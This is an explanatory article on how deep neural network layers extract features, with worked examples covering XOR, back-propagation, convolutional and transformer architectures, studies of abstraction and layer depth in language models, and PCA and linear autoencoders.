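# How deep networks extract features: dimensionality reduction, abstraction and learned relationships among data

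## What does a hidden layer do to its input?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. The input may be the brightness values of an image's pixels, or a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The output may be a score for each thing the image could show, or for each token that could come next. In between, the network computes features, which are quantities that do not appear in the raw data. An early layer of an image network may respond to edges, and a later one to wheels or faces.

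Researchers often describe what a hidden layer does as learned dimensionality reduction, in which a few numbers that capture the relationships among the data replace the many numbers in the raw input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a network that sorts such images into cats and dogs ends with one or two. The description is natural given those sizes, but it is less clear whether it fits what happens between the input and the output. Even a network small enough to work through by hand shows some of the difficulty.

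### Neurons, layers and representations

The elementary part of a network is the neuron, which many textbooks call a unit. It takes several numbers x1, ..., xn, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f, the nonlinearity:

a = f(w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wnxn + b)

The result, a single number, is the neuron's activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted sum, including the bias, is 0.87. The example's nonlinearity is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and here it turns 0.87 into 0.70. A simpler choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With a ReLU, the same neuron would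 output 0.87.

A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel. Their activations form a vector, h = f(Wx + b), where the matrix W has one row of weights for each neuron. The number of neurons is the layer's width. A layer between the input and the output is called a hidden layer, and its activation vector for a given input is its representation of that input.

Without the nonlinearity, a network of any depth could compute only what a single linear layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

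A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and encodes. Sometimes a single neuron encodes it. Often the feature is represented by a direction across several neurons, so a fixed weighted sum of their activations gives its value. In some cases, representing a feature requires a curved set of activations. A feature is therefore not the same thing as a neuron, although the two can coincide in very small networks.

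### Are these two bits different?

The exclusive or function (XOR) takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. As Jurafsky and Martin recount, Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron with a yes-or-no output cannot compute XOR. *The XOR Problem*, an online textbook chapter, lists that proof among the causes of a slump in neural network research that lasted until about 1986.

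The proof is short. A single neuron of this kind answers "yes" when w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero and "no" otherwise, so its boundary between the two answers is a straight line in the plane of x1 and x2. Suppose some line did the job. Then (0,1) and (1,0) must both come out positive:

w2 + b > 0 and w1 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0.

And (0,0) and (1,1) must not:

b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0.

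The same quantity would have to be above zero and not above zero. No such line exists. (There are sixteen yes-or-no functions of two bits, and XOR and its opposite, "are these two bits the same?", are the only ones with this problem.)

Now put a hidden layer of two neurons between the input and the output. Jurafsky and Martin use the following weights, which they take from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

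h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2h2

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2h2 | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

The output is right in all four cases. The hidden layer maps the four inputs to only three points in the plane of h1 and h2, (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1), because the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) go to the same point. The line h1 − 2h2 = ½ separates the "yes" point from the two "no" points.

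Without the ReLU, h2 for the input (0,0) would be −1 rather than 0, and the three hidden points would be (0,−1), (1,0) and (2,1). These lie on a straight line with the "yes" point in the middle, so no straight cut can separate it from both ends. The ReLU changes only that one number in the table, but this moves the first point off the line, and a straight cut can then separate the "yes" point from the other two.

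The hidden layer keeps one relationship between the two bits, the number that are on, and the output neuron can use it to work out whether they differ. The layer loses which bit was on, and nothing later in the network can recover that, because the two inputs with exactly one bit on produce identical activations. Counting neurons would not reveal this dimensionality reduction, since the layer has two neurons for two inputs, but both activations depend on a single number, x1 + x2.

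What a layer discards depends on its weights as well as on the task. A network with hidden neurons h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and output h1 + h2 also gives the correct answer for every input. But its hidden layer sends (1,0) and (0,1) to separate points and merges (0,0) with (1,1), so it keeps which bit was on when the two differ and loses whether both were on or off when they agree. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that training also produces different solutions to this task. In a sweep of two-neuron ReLU networks, the 296 successful ones fell into six qualitatively distinct types.

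### Extraction, selection and design by hand

The hidden layer performs feature extraction, which means it computes new quantities from the inputs. Feature selection only keeps some of the inputs and drops the rest. Selection does not help in the two-bit task. The value of x1 alone does not determine the answer, because x1 = 0 goes with "no" in one case and "yes" in another, and the same is true of x2. Keeping both leaves the input unchanged. The sum x1 + x2, which is not among the inputs, is enough to determine the answer. Extraction does not require a neural network. Principal component analysis, a much older method, extracts weighted sums of the inputs along which the data vary most.

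A person can also design features by hand. In the two-bit task, adding the product x1x2 as a third input allows the weighted sum x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 to give the right answer without a hidden layer. Much of machine learning used to work this way. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network classifier as logistic regression (which turns weighted sums of features into probabilities) applied to features learned by the earlier layers, instead of features from templates that people wrote using their knowledge of the subject.

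Designing features by hand requires knowing what to compute, and hardly anybody knows that for photographs or speech. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, favors learned features over engineered ones for many applications with abundant data, and adds that features learned for one task are often useful for others. It also says that a learned feature may have no easily explained interpretation. Hand-designed features are easier to interpret because a person chose what each one should represent.

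### How training sets the weights

The weights in the table above came from a textbook, but in practice training finds them. Several people developed the method in general use, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it widely known. Training starts from small random weights. The network computes its output y for each training example, and the error measures how far y is from the desired output d. In the 1986 paper, the error is half the squared difference, summed over all outputs and examples. The derivative of the error with respect to a weight is the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and the list of all these derivatives is the gradient. Gradient descent changes every weight by a small step opposite in sign to its derivative, then repeats the calculation with the new weights.

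Suppose, for example, that the two-bit network is finished except that the output neuron's weight on h2 is −1 where it should be −2. Three inputs still come out right, since h2 is zero for them. For (1,1) the output is 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, and the error is ½. The derivative of the error with respect to this weight is (y − d) × h2 = 1. With a step size of 0.1 the weight moves from −1 to −1.1, the output falls to 0.9 and the error to 0.405. If the other weights stay fixed, each further step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the weight creeps towards −2. (In real training they all move at once.)

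Hidden neurons are harder to train than output neurons because the training data include the correct outputs but not the correct hidden activations. Back-propagation solves this problem with the chain rule. It multiplies the error signal at the output by the weight connecting a hidden neuron to the output, which gives the effect of that neuron's activation on the error. It then uses this result to calculate the derivatives for the neuron's incoming weights. The same step carries the error signal back through any number of layers. Each hidden neuron thus learns to compute whatever lowers the output error, without anyone having to specify that computation beforehand.

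An early network is still a good illustration of what a hidden layer can learn to compute. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 12 kinds of relationship. Given a person and a relationship (Colin, has-aunt), the network had to activate the right relative. Each person had a separate input neuron, so nothing in the input encoded age, nationality or descent. The 24 inputs fed a layer of only six neurons. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right. Four facts are a tiny test, and the researchers had shrunk the weights slightly at every step, partly to make them easier to interpret. Still, the network learned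 to encode generation without being given it, and generation is useful for this task because an aunt, for example, belongs to the generation above.

Gradient descent can settle at a local minimum, a point where every small step increases the error although better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues met bad local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and found that a few extra connections let gradient descent get around them. According to *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016), gradient descent on randomly chosen portions of the data can train the minimal two-neuron XOR network, but versions that use all the data at every step sometimes get stuck. Extra neurons make training easier, which is one reason practical networks are far wider than their tasks strictly need.

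### Image networks and language models

In the fully connected networks described so far, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, needs fewer weights because each neuron receives input from only a small patch, perhaps three by three pixels, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. Each set of shared weights is called a filter. Applying a filter across the whole image produces a grid of activations that records where, and how strongly, its pattern occurs. A layer with many filters produces a stack of these grids, so its representation includes both the patterns and their locations. This representation can be very large. With 64 filters on a 112-by-112 grid, a layer holds 802,816 numbers, more than five times as many as the original 224-by-224 colour image. Later layers usually have coarser grids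 and more filters.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, holds a vector for each token of the text. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that vocabulary entry. Each layer then does two things. Its attention part copies information from the vectors of other tokens into this one, and its MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, essentially a hidden layer like those above) computes on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it:

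x ← x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x ← x + MLP(x)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but the number is the same at every layer of a given model, so it cannot fall as the contents become more abstract. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which led Elhage and colleagues to suspect that the layers communicate in superposition, with more features than dimensions and slightly overlapping directions. The stream's individual coordinates are not special, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour.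 Researchers therefore look for features in the stream as directions rather than as single coordinates.

Addition also affects whether information is lost. In the two-bit network, the hidden layer is the only route to the output, so any inputs it merges can no longer be distinguished. In a transformer, what one layer writes stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do little besides this cancelling. The network as a whole is still not a simple sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that if one adds a vector to the stream at some layer, every later layer receives a changed input, passes it through its nonlinearities and adds something different to the stream, so the total change at the end generally differs from the vector that was added.

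## What makes a feature abstract, and how do layers build abstract features?

The sum x1 + x2 in the two-bit network is a small example of an abstract feature, because it is the same for (0,1) and (1,0), and the answer does not depend on which bit is 1. Researchers use "abstract" for three different properties. A feature is invariant if its value stays the same when something irrelevant about the input changes. It is composed if a layer computes it from simpler features. It transfers if a rule learned in one context for reading it from the activations works unchanged in another.

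A good face detector may have all three properties, but a feature can have some of them without the others. For example, a neuron that responds only to a red triangle left of a blue circle combines simpler features but is more specific than any of them. The common claim that deeper layers hold more abstract features is therefore several claims, and each needs separate evidence.

### Invariance to irrelevant change

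The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), connects invariance with the old puzzle of how anyone can form a general category from particular examples whose details contradict one another. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once", a claim George Berkeley mocked. To form the category by leaving out irrelevant details, one would first have to know which details are irrelevant.

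Buckner's solution starts from geometry. If one moves, enlarges, rotates or reflects a triangle, its position, size and orientation may change, but it still has three sides. The properties that survive these transformations are the ones that matter for the category. A feature f is invariant to a transformation T if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every input x. Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks approximate this invariance in many small steps, a process he calls transformational abstraction. Each step converts the representation of an object, such as a chair, into a format that is more tolerant of "nuisance variation", such as changes in the chair's position or the angle of view. He limits the claim to recognising categories, and leaves open what else general intelligence or full-blown concepts would require.

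One such step can be very simple. Suppose one neuron has activation p for a dog's head facing left and another has activation q for a dog's head facing right. A neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(p + q) gives the same output whichever way the dog faces. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a similar arrangement in InceptionV1, an image network that Google researchers published in 2014.

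Invariance alone does not make a feature useful, since a neuron that outputs 5 for every image is invariant to everything. The feature also has to change when something relevant changes, and what is relevant depends on the task. For example, a network can ignore rotation when recognising triangles, but not when reading digits, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

### Composition from simpler features

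Pictures of what layers respond to are a major reason people believe that layers build complex features out of simple ones. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected activations of an image network back into pixels to see which patterns had caused them. Early layers responded to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, dog faces and whole objects. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio (2016) trained a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's activations. In the image networks they tested, probes on deeper layers were better at distinguishing the image classes.

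Neither result shows how one layer computes its features from the layer before. That requires looking at the weights, as Olah and colleagues did for InceptionV1. Its early neurons detect edges and short lines at particular angles. A curve detector a few layers later has positive weights from detectors of lines and slight curves that run along its own curve, and negative weights from detectors of curves that bend the opposite way. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) describe follow-up work that found curve circuits and similar mechanisms in several image networks.

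The best-known example is a car detector further up. Among its inputs are neurons that detect windows and neurons that detect wheels. The weights from the window detectors are positive in the upper part of the patch and negative in the lower part, and for the wheel detectors it is the other way round. A toy version with made-up weights is easy to compute by hand:

car = ReLU(windows above − windows below + wheels below − wheels above − 1)

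| Image patch | Windows above | Windows below | Wheels below | Wheels above | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Car upside down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House front | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron detects a relationship between parts, windows over wheels, rather than either part alone. It has some invariance too: thanks to the shared weights, it works wherever in the image the car is, though not if the car is on its roof. (Many neurons are less tidy than this one, and some respond to cats as well as cars.)

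### Transfer to a new context

The remaining property concerns the geometry of a whole layer. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) illustrates it with berries that vary in colour and shape. Someone who has learned to tell red from blue using only round berries should be able to do the same with long ones. Whether a linear classifier trained on the round berries also works on the long ones depends on how the layer arranges the four kinds of berry.

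Let a be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let b be 1 for round and −1 for long. Here are two possible arrangements:

| Berry | Rectangle (a, b) | Tetrahedron (a, b, ab) |
|---|---|---|
| Red, round | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Red, long | (1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Blue, round | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Blue, long | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |

In the two-coordinate version, the four points form a rectangle (here a square). In the three-coordinate version, every pair of points is 2√2 apart, so the points form a regular tetrahedron. They would also form a regular tetrahedron in a layer with one neuron for each kind of berry.

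Four berries can be split into two pairs in three ways: by colour, by shape, and by whether the product ab is 1 or −1. The split by ab is the same as the two-bit problem of the previous section. On the rectangle, a straight line can split the berries by colour or by shape, but not by ab. On the tetrahedron, a plane can make each of the three splits, because each is the sign of one coordinate. The tetrahedron is better if the aim is to allow as many classifications as possible.

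A colour classifier trained only on the round berries has the widest margin when its boundary lies halfway between the two training points. On the rectangle, this boundary is a = 0. The long berries fall on the correct sides of it with the same margin, so the classifier transfers perfectly. On the tetrahedron, the training points are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), which differ in the first and third coordinates, so the boundary is a + ab = 0. This sum is 1 − 1 = 0 for the red long berry and −1 + 1 = 0 for the blue long berry. Both lie exactly on the boundary, so with any noise the classifier performs at chance.

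Yet the tetrahedron's first coordinate does encode colour regardless of shape, and a classifier trained on all four berries would find it. Training on round berries alone does not single it out, because colour and the product ab always agree among them. A linear probe trained and tested on all the conditions can therefore score 100 percent on a layer that is not abstract in this sense. A test for abstraction has to train the probe on some conditions and measure its accuracy on others. *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi et al., 2020) uses such a test, called cross-condition generalisation, on recordings of neurons in monkeys.

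Multiplying the third coordinate by a number k between 0 and 1 gives a range of shapes, from the rectangle at k = 0 to the tetrahedron at k = 1. The colour boundary learned from round berries becomes a + k²ab = 0. The left side is 1 + k² for the red round berry and 1 − k² for the red long one, with the opposite signs for the blue berries. At k = ½ these values are 1.25 and 0.75, so the boundary still transfers to long berries, though with 60 percent of the margin it has for round ones, and the split by ab is still possible. A layer can therefore represent its main variables in a nearly flat shape and use a little extra height for exceptions.

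### Why training on many tasks favours the rectangle

Johnston and Fusi asked how the rectangular arrangement could arise from a representation that lacks it. To build such a representation, they trained a network to spread five variables over as many dimensions as possible without losing information. The result had close to 200 dimensions by one common measure, and about 4 percent of its neurons were active for any input. A classifier trained on one half of the variables' range did well there and much worse on the other half.

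Johnston and Fusi then fed this tangled representation to a second network and trained it on several yes-or-no tasks at once. In each task, the network had to decide which side of a random flat boundary the five variables lay on. With a single task, the representation in the last hidden layer collapsed onto a line, and with two it formed a flat two-dimensional arrangement. Once there were at least as many tasks as variables, classifiers trained on one half of the range worked well on the other. The same happened with reinforcement learning, and also when only a fraction of the tasks were closely related to the five variables.

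A plausible reason is that an output neuron can only draw a flat boundary through the last hidden layer. For one task, the layer needs to keep only one weighted sum of the variables, but ten tasks require ten different weighted sums of the same five variables. A layer that stores the variables along five straight directions supplies all ten. A tetrahedron-like arrangement would supply them too, so the tasks alone do not force the flat one; training must also tend to produce it. The experimenters had also chosen tasks whose boundaries were flat in the five variables. If most tasks had been like the split by ab, the rectangle would not have suited them.

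### A hierarchy in which everything can be counted

Nobody has the complete list of parts from which photographs are made, which makes it hard to say how much data a network needs in order to find them. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, got around this by inventing data with known parts. Their Random Hierarchy Model works like a small grammar. A class label expands into a few high-level features, as a picture might consist of a face, a body and a background. Each of those expands into lower-level features, and so on down to the symbols that the network receives. Five numbers describe a task:

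- n_c is the number of classes.
- L is the number of levels at which rules expand a feature.
- s is the number of lower-level features into which each feature expands, so an input has s^L symbols.
- v is the number of different features available at each level.
- m is the number of synonyms, which are the different expansions of the same feature.

The rules are random, except that no expansion ever belongs to two features, so every input has exactly one correct label.

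One setting used in the paper is n_c = m = v = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. The class expands into one of eight possible pairs of features. Each feature in that pair expands into one of eight pairs, and each of the resulting four features does the same, which gives an input of eight symbols. Generating an input therefore takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices with eight options each, so there are 8^7 = 2,097,152 different inputs per class and 16,777,216 across all eight classes.

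The efficient way to solve the task is to run the grammar backwards. If a network learns which pairs of symbols are synonyms, it can replace each pair by its common meaning and shorten the input from eight items to four, then to two, then to the class. Cagnetta and colleagues found that convolutional networks one layer deeper than the grammar learn the task from about

P* = n_c m^L

training examples, where they define P* as the smallest number that brings the test error below a tenth of what guessing would give. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. A further level would double the input to 16 symbols and raise the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion, but P* would only rise to 32,768.

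The formula can be explained by the fact that synonyms can be found by counting. Two pairs of symbols with the same meaning occur equally often with each class, while pairs with different meanings usually do not. The relative size of these differences, the signal, is about 1/√(m^L/(mv)). With P training examples, a given pair occurs in a given place and class about P/(n_c m v) times, so chance fluctuations in the counts, the noise, have a relative size of about 1/√(P/(n_c m v)). Setting the two equal gives P = n_c m^L. In the worked case, both expressions equal 1/√8, or about 0.35, at 4,096 examples. With a tenth of the data, the noise would be about three times the signal, too large for the counts to reveal the synonyms.

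The experiments also confirm that the networks use this solution internally. Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged synonyms in the input and measured how far a layer's activations moved, relative to the distance between two unrelated inputs. This ratio is near 1 if the layer distinguishes synonyms as sharply as unrelated inputs, and near 0 if it has become invariant to the exchange. The ratio dropped towards 0 at about P* examples. Invariance to synonyms at the lowest level appeared from the second layer on, at the next level from the third, and so on. In this task, then, each layer combines features and at the same time discards information about which synonym expressed them.

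Fully connected networks with a single hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs to learn the task. So did deep networks trained in a "lazy" regime, in which their internal features hardly change during training, so a deep architecture is not enough if it learns no features. Deep networks also needed local statistics. When the rules were chosen so that no pair of symbols at any level was more common in one class than in another, deep networks stayed close to chance accuracy in most cases, even when trained on more than 90 percent of all inputs. The smallest version of that altered task, with two classes, two features and two synonyms, extends XOR to longer strings of bits.

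It is uncertain how closely real data resemble the model. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, would need between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, roughly the number modern networks need. But the estimate assumes three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, and nobody has measured how many synonyms real photographs contain. The model also gives every input the same tree of expansions, whereas sentences differ in structure. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) studies a version in which the tree varies, and notes that formal learning results for deep convolutional networks trained layer by layer so far cover only the fixed tree.

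### Stages in language models

Most layers in a language model do not seem to strictly need the features that the layer just below has produced. Lad and colleagues tested this by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones, without retraining, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. Apart from such cases, the altered models kept between 72 and 95 percent of the original prediction accuracy. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting.

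The robustness of the middle layers is easier to understand with the residual stream in mind, since a missing layer leaves most of what the others wrote in place. Lad and colleagues suggest that training produces many fairly short paths through the network, which contribute to the output side by side. From these and other measurements they propose four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
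|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from context | Probes improve, but the next token is not yet readable |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
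| Residual sharpening | Remove candidates that no longer fit | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Part of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In the first half of the network, these predictions get little closer to the final one, although probes find more and more information about meaning. In the second half, they converge on the final prediction.

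Features become more abstract only until about halfway through the stages. They go from word fragments to words, then from syntax to meaning. After that, the representation moves back towards specific tokens, because the model has to output a specific token. The last layer of a language model is therefore not its most abstract one. Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that some kinds of token may be processed differently.

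Later work supports the detokenization stage in particular. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) copied activations from one run of a model into another and observed what changed, to trace how models assemble words from fragments. In Llama 2 7B, they found that this happens in two steps at layer 1. They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. The steps spanned one to five layers in models that encode token positions by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models with a learned vector for each position.

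### Do later layers build new features?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deeper models compose features that shallower ones cannot, or spread the same computation over more layers. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. They compared each layer's addition to the residual stream with what the stream already contained. An addition at right angles to the stream writes something new, one that points against it erases, and one that points along it strengthens what is there. After some early refinement, layers in the first half of the network mostly erased. Around the middle, the layers switched abruptly to strengthening, and their additions became smaller relative to the stream.

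Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed what later layers computed, although it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. Except for a few layers at the very top, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens. If late layers were computing intermediate results, such as the answer to one step of a problem, the model should use those results when processing later tokens. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

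Harder problems did not shift computation to later layers either, whether the difficulty lay in the mathematics or in the number of facts needed to answer a question. Linear maps trained to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one matched each layer of the larger model best with the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one, so the larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers.

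This evidence is strong for the models tested, but it has gaps. The researchers note that features in superposition could blur the comparison of directions, and that a layer can strengthen old features and add a new one at once. A linear map can also predict most of a vector but miss a small component that carries new information. Most of the layer measurements used only ten example problems. Transformers they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so the architecture allows this.

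Several follow-up studies find the same pattern. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) located the switch from erasing to strengthening in instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. On a test of everyday language, it always came between 58 and 69 percent of the way through the layers. Training on long chains of reasoning did not move the switch much, which suggests that such models gain by writing out more steps rather than by doing more computation per token. But the measures are not very reliable. One based on the logit lens put the effective depth of a single small model at layer 20, 1 or 24, depending on which of three tests was used, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability.

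*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) counts effective layers differently, treating a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation hurts performance. All 12 layers of a shallow model were effective, but only 18 of 32 were in a deeper one, so the 20 extra layers added only six effective ones. The deeper model still performed better. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the part of a model's prediction error caused by limited depth shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds that late layers mainly refine the prediction even in protein models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of text.

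Other researchers disagree about the effect of difficulty. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers settle easy predictions, such as function words, while content words, recalled facts and reasoning take until later layers. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues suspected that averages over long answers had hidden an effect, so they used short family stories with one-token answers. A model has to work out, for example, that the sister of Michael's son is Michael's daughter. Each question requires combining between two and ten relationships.

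In four of the larger models that Curth and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did badly at the task, so there was less to detect. The effect was clearest in models fine-tuned on these stories without trying to preserve their general language ability. One model answered up to 50 percent of ten-step stories correctly at a middle layer but only 10 percent at the last, perhaps because it had been trained to use a different answer format. Curth and colleagues call the evidence for ordinary pretrained models limited, but it weakens the claim that processing depth never depends on the problem.

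Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure the dependence between layers directly. Let g_i(h) be what layer i adds when the residual stream is h, and let j be the next layer. The part of layer j's contribution that exists only because layer i came first is

g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

The joint part of a run of layers' contribution is what remains after subtracting everything that any smaller group within the run can account for. If it is zero, the layers work independently. The study tracked the joint part in seven models through pretraining, measuring it relative to the size of the last layer's contribution. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, this ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of neighbouring layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for runs of six. The ratio can exceed 1 because the joint part combines several hypothetical contributions. In every model, and for runs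 of every length from two to six, deleting the joint part hurt the prediction of text more than deleting a random vector of the same size.

So the layers of a trained model do more than make small, independent corrections, even though models work well after losing a layer. This is compatible with what Csordás and colleagues found, because in the Pythia model that Kim and Lim map in detail, the joint computation concentrates in the earlier layers. Kim and Lim also measured only neighbouring layers, and a layer can depend on the one before it merely to sharpen the same prediction. To show composition like that of the car detector, someone also has to identify the feature that the layers compute together, as Olah and colleagues did with windows and wheels.

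## In what sense is learning features a reduction of dimensions?

In statistics, reducing the dimensions of a dataset usually means replacing many measurements with a few weighted sums of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to choose those sums. An example with just two measurements can show what PCA keeps and discards.

Suppose two thermometers hang at opposite ends of a greenhouse. Let x1 and x2 be their noon readings, rescaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the year. Warm days are warm at both ends, so the readings have a correlation of 0.9. PCA looks for the weighted sum z = u1x1 + u2x2 with the largest variance, under the condition that u1² + u2² = 1. (Without that condition, larger weights would always give a larger variance.) The variance of z is

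u1² + u2² + 2 × 0.9 × u1u2 = 1 + 1.8u1u2

The variance is largest, at 1.9, when both weights are 1/√2, and smallest, at 0.1, when the weights are 1/√2 and −1/√2. So the readings vary most along x1 + x2, the overall warmth of the greenhouse, and least along x1 − x2, the difference in warmth between its ends.

With more variables, one finds these directions from the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. Here its rows are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (1.9, 1.9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1). Both vectors keep their direction, so they are eigenvectors of the matrix, and the factors that scale them, 1.9 and 0.1, are their eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector.

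The two eigenvalues add up to the total variance of 2, so the sum of the readings alone keeps 1.9/2 = 95 percent of it. To estimate both readings from their sum, one can use their average for each. If the readings are 1.2 and 0.8, both estimates are 1.0. Over the year, the squared errors of the two estimates add up to 0.1 on average, which is the eigenvalue of the discarded direction.

### Autoencoders

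An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its first half, the encoder, turns the input into a short list of numbers, called the code, in a narrow middle layer. Its second half, the decoder, reconstructs the input from the code alone. Training lowers the reconstruction error, which is usually the squared difference between input and reconstruction. The data needs no labels because each input is also the desired output.

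The simplest autoencoder has one hidden layer and no nonlinearities. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the best such network does the same thing as PCA. If the code has p numbers, the network minimizes reconstruction error by projecting the data onto the subspace spanned by the p eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix that have the largest eigenvalues. They also proved that the error has no other local minima.

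The proof starts by fixing the decoder. A linear decoder can only produce outputs in a flat subspace with at most p dimensions, and the best encoder sends each input to the nearest point of that subspace. The error is then the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace. If the decoder can vary too, the gradient is zero only where eigenvectors span the subspace. If one of these eigenvectors has a smaller eigenvalue than an eigenvector outside the subspace, tilting the subspace slightly towards the outside eigenvector lowers the error, so this cannot be a minimum.

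In the greenhouse, a code of one number means that the decoder's outputs lie on a line. If that line runs along x1 − x2, the error is 1.9. Tilting it by an angle θ towards x1 + x2 changes the error to

1.9 − 1.8 sin²θ

The slope at θ = 0 is zero, so gradient descent that began exactly there would not move. But any tilt lowers the error, and at 90 degrees the error reaches its minimum of 0.1. The point at θ = 0 is a saddle point, where the error falls in some directions but not in others. With ten inputs and a code of three numbers, there are 120 ways to choose three eigenvectors, of which one gives the minimum and the other 119 give saddle points. Baldi and Hornik thought training was unlikely to get stuck at a saddle point in practice.

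The result determines the subspace but not what each code neuron computes. For example, an encoder that outputs 5(x1 + x2), with a decoder that multiplies by 0.1, gives the same reconstruction as taking the average. With several code neurons, any invertible mixture of the principal components works equally well, so even in this simple case a single neuron need not correspond to a single component. Baldi and Hornik expected training to find a rather random-looking mixture.

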